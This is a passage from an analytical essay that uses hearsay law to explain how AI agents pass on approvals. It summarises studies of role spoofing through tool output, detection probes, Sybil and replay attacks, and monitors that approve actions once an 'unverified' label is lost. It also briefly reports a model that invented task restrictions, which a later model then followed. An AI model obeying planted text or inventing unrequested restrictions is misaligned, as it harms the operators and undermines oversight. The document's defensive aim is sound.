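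In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent the correct role internally without acting on it. They gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarize, and varied the formatting independently. A probe distinguished the two with a score of about 0.92 on the same scale, even when the formatting suggested the wrong role. In one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, altering this role signal in the early and middle layers never changed which tool the model chose, but altering it in some later layers changed 82% to 98% of the choices.

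The two results are compatible because the models in the second study were small and the role depended on the user's wording, not on a label that conflicted with the text. Yu and colleagues' finding is still discouraging for the payments agent, because even if a probe showed that the agent's model had correctly identified a message as coming from the customer, the shop couldn't assume that the model would act accordingly.

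### Planted requests against real ones

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested larger commercial models in October. Attack success rates alone are hard to interpret, because a model may refuse a harmful request whoever sends it. So the team sent each request twice, once as a real user message and once as text planted in a tool's output and made to look like a user message. The ratio of the two success rates shows how close the models came to treating the planted text as a real user message.

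| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when planted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Four of the six models followed an attacker's requests about as often as the user's. (Claude Opus 5's figure above 100% is probably due to chance.) Claude Opus 5 followed the fewest requests from real users, but that caution didn't help it tell users from impostors. In a second test, the planted requests were ordinary office tasks that no model had reason to refuse. Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time.

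The researchers let the attacker put any text into a tool's output, but a careful shop would filter some of it. Their percentages are therefore closer to a worst case than to what the shop should expect on an average day.

They also found that models rely on different mixtures of cues. Misleading formatting fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading content hardly ever did, whereas GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to content. Training one model to resist misleading content gave it little resistance to misleading formatting, and training against formatting didn't help with content at all. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports similar variety across 14 open models and almost 1.9 million replies. In every Qwen model, a policy placed first in the system instructions lost most conflicts with later lines, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss models it won most of them when it had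 any effect. A shop that changes the model behind its payments agent may therefore change whom the agent obeys.

### Can the shop detect the confusion?

The simplest test for such an attack is to ask the model who sent the passage. When Edelman and colleagues tried this, it worked very well at first. Models named the wrong source when an attack had fooled them and the right one otherwise. Then the researchers tried attacks that anticipated the question. Gemma 4 31B now named the wrong source for almost none of the planted passages, and Qwen3.5-27B for only a quarter, so the test missed most of the attacks.

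Their better method uses probes again. The software that runs a model always has the true role of each message, so it can compare that role with the probe's reading and raise an alarm when they differ. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations that were filled with random text and contained no attacks. The probes separated clean conversations from attacked ones almost perfectly, with false alarms on no more than 1% of clean ones. They also outperformed classifiers trained on realistic attacks.

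A lawyer can't check whom a juror believes to be speaking, but probes can check this in a model. They require access to the model's internal state, so a shop that rents a model depends on the provider to use them. The probes also catch only text that poses as someone else's, so they would miss a customer who writes "your manager already okayed this." The support agent may correctly attribute that sentence to the customer and still believe it.

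### Labels that the model can't override

A defender of the hearsay analogy could reply that role confusion is a fault in one component, which the shop can work around. Software outside the model can record where each message came from and check that record before any money moves. The payments agent would then be in the judge's position again, because planted text could mislead it about an approval but couldn't change the record of who had spoken.

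This reply has good support. Edelman and colleagues point out that a program can easily work out the true role, because the real boundaries between messages use reserved symbols that ordinary text can't contain. Safin and colleagues tested checks outside the model by replacing their reviewing agent with a compromised one that forged every approval. Every unsafe task went ahead without the outside checks, and none did with them. When the attacker also had the signing secret, all the protection came from a separate list of permitted actions. That list matched the correct answer on all 60 tasks, so the result shows that software can enforce a good list but doesn't show that a good list is easy to write.

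The reply works for any decision the gate can make alone. If refunds above $100 need approval from the finance manager's own account, it doesn't matter who the payments agent thinks is speaking. The reply works less well for decisions that require reading. In Debi and colleagues' test, the planted text was in the merchant's product description, where a correct source label would have placed it, and the agent still put the attacker's shoes first. A judge who found "rule for the plaintiff" in an exhibit wouldn't feel bound to obey it. An outside label can't give the model that independence, but it can limit the effects of the model's mistakes.

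A label also identifies only the last sender. The support agent's message about order 81 would be correctly labelled as the support agent's even if the sentence about the manager came from the customer. To identify the customer, a label would have to stay with that sentence as agents pass it on, and agents can lose such labels even without an attacker.

Until the shop can arrange that, the gate should probably ignore the report. A valid signature from the manager had a likelihood ratio of 47.5. If the report is independent of the signature and an attacker can produce it in 90% of unapproved cases, adding the report raises the ratio only to about 50.

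## Do copies of an agent or a message add evidence?

If one report of an approval is weak evidence, the shop could ask for more. Suppose there is no attacker, and three agents each tell the payments agent that the finance manager approved a $120 refund on order 81. Each report has the original likelihood ratio of 19. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply to 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859. When the manager approves only one request in a hundred, a single report raises the chance of approval to about 16%, and three independent reports raise it to nearly 99%.

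The multiplication works because independent false reports rarely coincide. If each agent independently reports 5% of unapproved refunds as approved, all three do so together for about one unapproved refund in 8,000. But if the second and third agents only repeat what the first told them, all three are wrong whenever the first is, which is one unapproved refund in 20. The ratio stays at 19 no matter how many agents repeat the report.

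Courts value agreement between witnesses for the same reason. Under Rule 615 of the federal evidence rules, a party can generally have witnesses kept out of the courtroom while others testify, so that they can't match their stories. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that needlessly repeats what the court has already heard. The principle is much older than these rules. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes how hadith scholars, who assess reports about the Prophet Muhammad, let a second chain of narrators strengthen a report only if that chain was independent of the first.

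### How many witnesses are ten agents?

Copies of one model usually fall between independence and pure repetition. They share training and instructions, and often read the same email, but their contexts may differ and their output varies slightly at random. The correlation between their errors, *r*, measures this overlap and runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If *r* is 0.8, a second agent makes a false report in 81% of the cases where the first one does, rather than the 5% expected if their errors were unrelated. If reports of real approvals are correlated to the same degree, two agreeing reports have a combined likelihood ratio of about 23, compared with 361 for two independent reports.

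For larger groups there is a standard formula for the effective number of witnesses:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula for how many independent agents a group is worth comes from averaging measurements. If each of *n* measurements has an error variance of *v*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, their average has a variance of *v*(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of *m* independent measurements has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Ten agents with *r* = 0.8 therefore count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here.

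*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact when agents' errors follow a bell curve with the same spread and every pair of agents has equally correlated errors. For yes-or-no reports, the formula is an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates that, in its setting, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.70, while the formula gives 1.88.

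The assumption of equal correlation can matter more. Suppose that nine of the ten reports come from perfect copies of one agent and the tenth comes from a human clerk whose mistakes are independent of theirs. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is again 0.8, so the formula again gives 1.2 independent reports. That figure is right if the payments agent gives all ten reports equal weight. If it knows which nine come from copies, it can count those nine as one report and the clerk's as another, for a total of two independent reports.

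### Measured overlap between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

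Later studies estimated effective numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) repeatedly asked a single model to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

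| Panel | Average correlation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each prompted in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Sixteen votes from one model (*The Judge Knows When It Knows*) | 0.34 to 0.51 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

Bigger panels don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 on yes-or-no errors. Using models from different companies doesn't help much either. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. However, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones (a correlation of 0.07), so mixing the two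 kinds adds some independence.

A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate, but its agreement justifies less confidence than agreement among independent models would. The three leading models in the table were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote beat that of a more varied panel of eleven. But when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer on questions where people often disagree.

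None of these tasks involves reporting an approval. Bara's experiment is closer, because copies of one small model all read a memo and reported a fictional company's revenue, which they had to work out from three figures. The memo itself could be somewhat wrong. Copies that read the same memo tended to misread it in the same way, with a correlation of 0.72 between their reading errors. Including the memo's own error, which every copy inherits, raises the correlation to about 0.81, so 32 copies provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent reports. When Bara treated the 32 reports as independent, ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time contained it only 26% of the time.

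The result changed when the copies read different documents. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, treating the reports as independent gave ranges that were right 93% of the time, even though the same model had written them all. For order 81, this suggests that the shop should vary the sources before it varies the models. Having one agent read the approval system and another the manager's sent mail would probably add more evidence than having three companies' models read the customer's email. This applies at least to honest mistakes, but it may not apply to planted text, because a text that fools one copy may well fool them all.

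### Can the payments agent tell copies from confirmations?

Besides the messages themselves, the payments agent needs to know where each report came from. Suppose that two agents, each right 95% of the time, report the approval in identical words, and that the chance of approval was 50% before they reported. If one copied the other, the chance is now 95%. If they found out separately, it is 99.7%. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports and their reliability can give the right answer in both cases.

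Without that information, models can mistake repetition for support. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false claims about invented people. When three identical news reports replaced one, acceptance rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies, but it accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings. A note that the reports came from a single source cut its acceptance to zero for identical copies and to 36% for reworded ones.

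An attacker can reword copies of a message with almost no effort. Metales and colleagues had three models each rewrite 200 articles, and their text-matching software linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

Some more recent models can weigh reports correctly if they are told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated how strongly the reports from each source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed them almost exactly as probability theory requires, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three perfect copies as about 2.9 reports instead of one.

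Telling every agent to count each source once made the two best models' answers worse when reports from one source erred independently, because the models discarded good evidence. If three agents read a blurred scan of the manager's note, the second and third readings may correct a careless first one, but they can't show that the note is genuine. A better approach is for each message to identify the record it relies on, so that the payments agent can see when three reports all trace back to one email.

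### One attacker, ten names

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many unrelated ones, which honest copies don't do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers under several identities. The agent can then create a false consensus, or build up one identity's reputation by praising it from the others.

Source names alone can make copies of a claim more persuasive. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims when three copies carried the names of three different news outlets, and none when all three carried the same outlet's name.

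Signatures don't solve this, because an attacker who registers ten agents can give each its own key, and all ten signatures will be valid. The shop has to decide whose reports to count before any messages arrive. It can ignore reports from agents it did not enrol itself, just as it ignores approvals from keys that aren't on its list. Producing false witnesses is harder in court, where someone who wants ten has to find ten people willing to lie under questioning.

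### People copy one another too

A defender of the hearsay analogy can fairly say that much of this is also true of people. Witnesses talk to one another outside the courtroom and read the same newspapers, and the newspapers copy one another. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Bara cites experiments by the economists Enke and Zimmermann in which people also counted information from a common source twice.

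Kohli found that nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones, while ten human answers to the same questions counted as 4.0 to 5.8. The human estimate could be quite inaccurate, because Kohli drew the answers at random from a pool, as if the people were interchangeable. But the figures suggest that people's answers are also far from independent, and that models' answers are even further from it.

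When sources are shared, agents differ from human witnesses mostly in degree, so a court's suspicion of witnesses who have conferred is a good guide for the payments agent. Agents are easier to separate. A court can keep witnesses apart during a trial but usually can't undo what they said to one another beforehand, while an engineer can start a fresh copy that has seen nobody else's report. But separated copies still share errors from training, and a thousand copies are easy to make. The payments agent should therefore treat copies as little more than one witness unless they have read different sources.

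### Presenting a valid approval twice

Copying a message raises a different problem when the message is an operative act, because each copy may take effect again. If Maria's neighbour repeats her story five times, the court gains no evidence, but nobody owes more money. The manager's signed "I approve a $120 refund on order 81" gives permission to pay. Anyone can copy it exactly, and the signature on each copy will pass the check. An attacker who intercepts the message could resend it to collect a second refund, and an honest support agent that never received a reply could trigger one by trying again.

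Security engineers call the resending of a valid message a replay. Banks had the same problem with paper cheques and dealt with it by cancelling each one after paying it. A payments agent can't cancel every copy of a file, so it has to keep a record of what it has already accepted.

In Ghosh's protocol, the recipient, the time and the one-time number in a signed message each stop a different kind of replay. Suppose the payments agent accepts the request for order 81 at 10:00, and somebody then sends copies of it:

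| Where and when the copy arrives | What stops it | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same payments agent, at 10:02 | The one-time number | A list of numbers it has recently accepted |
| The same payments agent, the next day | The time limit | A correct clock |
| Another company's payments agent | The named recipient | Its own identity |
| A second copy of the shop's payments agent, at 10:02 | The one-time number | A list that both copies share |

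The remedies depend on one another. A one-time number protects the shop only while the payments agent stores it, and without a time limit the agent would have to store every number forever. By default, Ghosh's protocol refuses any message dated more than five minutes from the receiver's clock, so the receiver can safely delete older numbers. It keeps at most 4,096 numbers per sender. When the list is full, it drops the oldest entry and refuses any message from that sender with the same date as that entry or an earlier one. If the payments agent restarts and loses its list, it refuses every message signed before the new list began. An honest sender may then have to ask again, but that does much less harm than a second refund.

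The last row of the table is easy to overlook. If a shop runs ten copies of its payments agent on a busy day and each copy keeps its own list, the shop could pay the same request ten times.

However, the one-time number is part of the message, not the approval, so the support agent could attach the old approval to a new message with a new number. Ghosh warns that one approval can cover every later request with identical details unless those details include a unique request number. A broader permission has a similar weakness. If the manager allows refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for an hour, two requests for $120 would each fit within the limit but total $240.

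The shop therefore needs a second record that lists each approval's serial number and the amount paid under it. It should keep each entry at least until the approval expires. The software has to check and update this record in a single step before it sends the money. Otherwise, if two requests arrive at the same moment, it could find the approval unused both times and pay twice. The record also helps the honest support agent whose reply went missing, because the payments agent can look up the serial number and answer that it has already paid the refund.

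## Does the warning "unverified" survive a chain of relays?

Suppose the customer writes "your manager already okayed this", and the support agent reports, "UNVERIFIED: the customer says the finance manager approved a $120 refund on order 81." A second agent condenses the day's messages, and a third stores a shorter version in memory. The payments agent then reads, "The $120 refund on order 81 is authorized." Each agent only shortened what it had received, and no attacker forged anything, but the message lost its verification status, the record of whether anyone has checked the claim.

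### Hearsay within hearsay

Courts also deal with second-hand accounts of second-hand accounts. Under *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay* (1975) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the hearsay rule doesn't exclude such an account "if each part of the combined statements conforms with an exception to the rule". A committee comment on Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, gives the example of a hospital record that quotes a patient complaining of pain. The patient's words fall under the exceptions for statements about present feelings and medical treatment, and the hospital's entry under the exception for business records. If the entry repeated a visitor's gossip, it would be excluded, as the bystander's account was in *Johnson v. Lutz*.

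Leaving aside whether an agent can be a declarant, at least two parts of the message about order 81 would need a hearsay exception: the customer's claim and the support agent's report of it. A very reliable support agent could at best satisfy the rule for its own report. The customer's claim was a request for money and fits no obvious exception, so the message fails the rule no matter how many careful agents relay it.

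A chain of hearsay in which every part qualifies for an exception may still be less reliable than a single report. The commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay* (1980), however, states that the guarantee of trustworthiness in such a chain is "as great as for single-level hearsay". The philosopher John Locke took the opposite view almost three centuries earlier in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He noted that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record but not a copy of a copy, and concluded more generally that "each remove weakens the force of the proof". He also complained about people who trust a claim more because many others have repeated it.

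The refund figures support Locke. Suppose every agent makes mistakes as often as the support agent did at the start. Each agent then passes on 95% of the approvals it hears of, and reports an approval in 5% of the cases where it heard of none. With two agents, a real approval leads to a report if both are right (0.95 × 0.95) or if their mistakes cancel out (0.05 × 0.05), which happens 90.5% of the time. A request without approval leads to a report if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 9.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90.5 divided by 9.5, or about 9.5.

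| Agents in the chain | Likelihood ratio | An even chance of approval becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 95% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 90.5% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 80% |

### Forwarding and summarizing

Locke was thinking of people who retell a story or copy a document by hand. Software can forward a message without changing a character, in which case the ratio stays at 19 no matter how long the chain is.

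Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a general version of this. Let Y be the truth, M₀ the original evidence and Mₖ the message after step k. If no agent along the way learns anything new, the information about Y that a chain of L steps loses is

I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

Each term is the information about Y that one message contains and the next one lacks. No term can be negative, so passing a message along never makes it better evidence. But a term is zero if the step preserves everything relevant to the decision, as exact forwarding always does.

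Accuracy can fall sharply when agents rewrite each other's messages. Ao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 200 multiple-choice questions. A single agent got 90.7% right, but a chain of three got 43.5% and a chain of five got 22.5%, about the same as guessing. When three agents passed on probabilities for the possible answers, accuracy was 75.2%, so the form of the message mattered as well as the number of agents.

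*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of changing agents from the effect of summarizing. Six models played small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. A chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss.

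Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. In the games where the loss was largest, letting each writer read the full record before writing its note recovered 70% to 82% of that loss, even though the notes did not get longer. Telling writers to record their evidence made little difference. Liu's agents had to work out rules, which is harder than repeating that nobody has checked a claim. The result still suggests that any summary the shop needs for the payments agent should be written by an agent from the original messages, never from an earlier summary.

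### What a missing label does to a decision

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when the word "unverified" disappears. The experiment used monitors, which are models that read a proposed action and approve or refuse it. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with verified authorization. One was to issue a $480 refund described in a support ticket. Each monitor saw every action under four conditions:

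- **No claim.** The monitor saw only the request.
- **Label present.** A note added, "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized."
- **Label missing.** The note said only, "this action is authorized."
- **Verified.** The note said, "VERIFIED: this action is authorized."

The table gives the percentage of risky actions that six of the eleven monitors approved.

| Monitor | No claim | Label present | Label missing | Verified |
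|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the label raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. These monitors approved actions at nearly the same rate when a claim had no stated status as when it was marked verified (last two columns). Six of the eleven monitors, including Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral, approved most risky actions even with the label. For Qwen2.5-3B, mentioning authorization raised approval from 4% to 99%, even though the same sentence included a warning that nobody had verified it.

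Hu removed the words "Planner-Agent asserts that" along with the label, so some of the effect could come from losing the source. A further test suggests the label matters more. When Hu replaced "UNVERIFIED" with "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% under the original label. The support agent should therefore write both that the customer is the source and that nobody has checked the claim.

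Nine of these models were small, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the other two were inexpensive hosted models, so the approval rates are poor estimates for the leading models of late 2026. In one of the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 never acted on an unsigned false claim. But companies often use small models for routine checks, such as a $120 refund, because they are cheap.

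### Where the label gets lost

Hu then looked at what summarizing and memory agents do to a labelled claim. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether the label's meaning had survived, even if the word had changed. Summarizers lost it in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries, while five models that compressed messages into memory notes lost it in 36% to 90% of notes. The task seems to matter at least as much as the model, since Llama-3.1-8B had the worst score at compressing memory but kept the label in about 98% of cases as a summarizer.

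In a full pipeline, a claim labelled "unverified" passed through a summarizer and a memory compressor before it reached a monitor. Monitors approved between 0% and 5% of risky actions with the label intact, and between 57% and 81% after the two steps, depending on the monitor.

While the label was intact, the monitors also refused 47% to 100% of 16 safe actions, such as sending a standard receipt to a customer. After the two steps, they refused none. So the label made these monitors more cautious about everything, without making them better at telling safe actions from risky ones. A shop that preserved the label but relied on such a monitor would still refuse many legitimate requests.

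A warning can also fail when its wording survives. When Llama wrote the summaries, wording about the claim's status survived 98% of the time, but the two monitors Hu tested this way still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorization first and the caveat last, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A reader can easily think the second sentence refers to some other check.

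Summaries make other claims look more certain too. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), 62.5% of summaries presented an unresolved ambiguity as settled. Summaries can also add rules that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) cites an OpenAI report of a model that invented restrictions on its task and wrote them into a summary. Its successor then followed them.

### How fast the losses add up

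Even the best memory compressor in Hu's tests lost the label's meaning 36% of the time. If each step independently lost it at that rate, the meaning would survive three steps about 26% of the time (0.64³). With the worst compressor, it would survive about one time in a thousand. Later agents can't repair the loss unless they go back to the source, because they never saw the label.

Assuming that each step alters claims independently probably overstates the loss when one model handles every step. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through chains of five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. When one model filled all five places, 74.7% of the claims kept their original meaning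 after the first step. If every step independently preserved that share, 23% would remain intact after five, but 62.7% did, perhaps because a model changes little in a sentence that it has already put in its own words.

A chain of five different models did worse, with 31.3% of claims intact at the end. The proportion dropped from 79.3% to 41.6% when Mistral 7B rewrote Llama's output. Cao and Dou tested only one order of models, so Mistral's position in the chain may have contributed. The drop still suggests that the shop should look for its worst relay before worrying about the number of relays.

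### Telling agents to be careful

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Hu told six monitors that an authorization counts only if somebody has explicitly verified it, and that otherwise they must refuse the request or refer it to someone else. Under this rule, losing an "unverified" label should do no harm, because a claim with no label counts as unverified.

The rule is sound, but small models apply it unreliably. It worked well for Qwen2.5-14B, which stopped reacting to the missing label and still approved 99% of safe requests marked as verified. However, Llama approved only 2% of those requests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B became more sensitive to the missing label.

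Instructions worked better in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied warnings that survive in a weaker form. In its example, a reviewer notes that a document must not go out before a security review, the next message describes the missing review as a formality, and the last agent sends the document. Compressing messages over several steps weakened or removed 97.2% of such warnings. In one set of damaged messages, agents chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Asking them to check for authorization cut this to 1.6%, although the messages were just as damaged.

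Sun and colleagues also repaired the same messages by restoring four items. For order 81, the repaired message might read:

- **Status:** stop, do not pay.
- **Missing:** the finance manager's approval.
- **Who can supply it:** the finance manager.
- **Until then:** tell the customer that the refund is pending.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, no agent chose the forbidden action after the full repair. Hu's repair, a tag at the end of the message saying that the claim was unverified, lowered approval by only 15 to 27 points. The two experiments used different tasks and models, and Sun and colleagues also corrected the recommended action where necessary, so their repair did more than restore a warning. It is still plausible that "do not pay until the manager approves" works better than "unverified" because the agent doesn't have to work out what to do.

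### Labels as structured data

Another remedy is to store the label separately from the prose. Cao and Dou reran their chains with a structured record for each claim. The record listed the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and each agent had to return both the claim and the record in fixed fields.

| After five agents | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| One model: claims with meaning unchanged | 62.7% | 97.0% |
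| One model: unsupported details, as a share of the output | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five models: claims with meaning unchanged | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Five models: unsupported details, as a share of the output | 59.0% | 2.9% |

These are large improvements, but it isn't clear how much the labels contributed. A model may tend to copy a claim when it fills in a form and to rewrite it when asked for a summary. The text-only instructions also asked for a "concise verified summary" although nobody had verified anything, which may have encouraged confident wording. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately or measure whether the record helped a later agent make better decisions.

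The record survived less often than the claim. When one model ran the whole chain, between 84% and 94% of outputs at each step reproduced the record correctly. If errors at each step were independent, about 60% of records would come through all five steps intact. In the mixed chain, Mistral reproduced only 64.6% of records correctly. The next model, Granite, scored 99.9%, but this shows only that it copied what it received.

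Hu found that an "unverified" status can be less likely to survive summarization in a data field than in a sentence. Llama-3.1-8B kept it in every summary when it came in a sentence, but in only 10% when it came in a field. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B kept it in 20% to 25% of summaries when it came in a sentence and in 85% to 88% when it came in a field.

The shop should therefore have ordinary software, not a model, copy the label from message to message. The software also needs a rule for labeling new text. A cautious rule would give each summary the lowest status of anything the agent read while writing it, and raise that status only after a check against the approval system. The label then can't disappear, but it may spread too far, because one unverified message out of fifty would make the whole summary count as unverified. Labeling each claim separately would avoid this, if the software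 can tell which message each sentence in the summary came from.

### Grading every transmitter

Raja's framework goes further and rates whoever passes a claim on. Hadith scholars kept biographical records of narrators, judged their honesty and precision, and expected every report to come with its complete chain of narrators. Raja applies this approach to AI agents through a registry that grades each agent as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, separately for each subject. An agent loses its grade when its model changes. A chain gets the grade of its worst member, and a chain with a missing link counts as weak however good the other links are.

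Raja describes Rule 805 as a legal version of this weakest-link principle. The scholars also distinguished repeating exact words from paraphrasing them, and often held paraphrase to a stricter standard because it depends on the narrator's own understanding. This resembles Roth's distinction between conduits and sources.

Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. Four simulated transmitters corrupted between 1% and 18% of the claims they handled. The framework blocked all 4,057 claims that had passed through a transmitter with a "rejected" grade, and it identified the transmitter responsible each time. It also worked out suitable grades for three of the four transmitters from audits of their output. It could not grade the fourth, which was the worst, because it never had enough audited claims from it on any one subject. In a shop, the framework could likewise leave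 a rarely used agent ungraded, and an otherwise good chain that includes that agent could still receive the second-highest grade.

None of the claims that the framework released without reservations or with a caveat were corrupted, but it released at most 4.8% of all claims. Releasing so few would itself keep errors rare, just as a payments agent that refused 95 of every 100 refunds would rarely pay a false one. Raja compared the framework with a method that released claims according to a confidence score, and about 15% to 16% of the claims that method released were corrupted. But it released between 20% and 90% of all claims, so the two error rates aren't comparable. The confidence scores also had almost no relation to the errors, by design. Raja calls the comparison inconclusive and attributes the framework's low release rate to a separate program that checked the content of each claim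 and could rarely reach a verdict.

The weakest-link rule also ignores the length of the chain. In the earlier calculation, five agents with a likelihood ratio of 19 each formed a chain with a ratio of 3.9, but the rule would give that chain the same grade as a single agent. The Hawaii commentary has the same weakness. Raja acknowledges that two passes through the same lossy agent are worse than one, but the current software doesn't penalize the second pass. The rule is useful for rejecting chains with a bad link, but for a long chain of fairly good links, the shop would do better to follow Locke.

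### Is the legal rule wrong, or do agents not follow it?

Rule 805 would have stopped the refund on order 81, because it requires each part of the message to qualify for a hearsay exception, and the customer's claim doesn't. The monitors that approved such claims weren't applying anything like this rule. Hu's results, in which agents drop a warning that people would pass on, are therefore weak evidence against the legal analogy.

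Courts exclude hearsay by default, but most of Hu's monitors treated a missing label as permission. If a gate blocks any refund that lacks the manager's signature, a lost label may delay a genuine refund but doesn't release a false one.

The analogy is weaker where it assumes that the chain of relays is visible. A court can apply Rule 805 only if it knows how many people the statement passed through. If the neighbour told a cousin about the van and the cousin testified, a lawyer could ask, "How do you know?" and the cousin would have to name the neighbour. Witnesses may forget their sources, but they can usually say whether they saw something or heard about it. A payments agent that reads "the refund is authorized" can't tell from the sentence that the claim came from a customer, and the agent that wrote the summary may no longer have the original message in its context.

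Rule 805 therefore works for agents only if the shop keeps the chain visible. If every summary includes the customer's words, "your manager already okayed this," the payments agent can see that the only evidence of the manager's approval is a claim by the person asking for the money.

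## What takes the place of the oath?

Even if the shop keeps every relay visible, nobody who passed on the claim about order 81 has sworn to tell the truth. Nearly all hearsay is also unsworn, which is one reason courts distrust it. Maria, for example, wasn't under oath when she told her neighbour about the van. But a court can remedy this by swearing in the neighbour, and Maria too if someone can find her, whereas the shop has no obvious way to swear in the support agent.

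An oath reminds witnesses to tell the truth, commits them personally to doing so, and exposes them to prosecution for perjury if they lie. Agents may have a partial substitute for each of these.

### How much the law relies on oaths

The Advisory Committee suspected that the oath had lost some of its force, and it pointed out in its notes on Rule 801 that an oath alone has never been enough to keep a statement from being hearsay. If Maria had sworn a written statement the next morning, it would still be hearsay at a trial she didn't attend. Of the many traditional exceptions, only the one for testimony at an earlier hearing requires the speaker to have been under oath.

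Some courts have put more weight on oaths, and have said that nobody should lose an important right because of statements made without fear of a perjury charge. Congress was divided when it enacted the rules in 1975. A Senate committee saw no need for a witness's earlier, contradictory statement to have been made under oath, because the witness would now have to explain it under oath, but the final text required it. Evidence law therefore gives the oath some weight, but much less than cross-examination, so the lack of an oath is probably a weaker objection to the hearsay analogy than it first appears.

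### Do oaths make people more honest?

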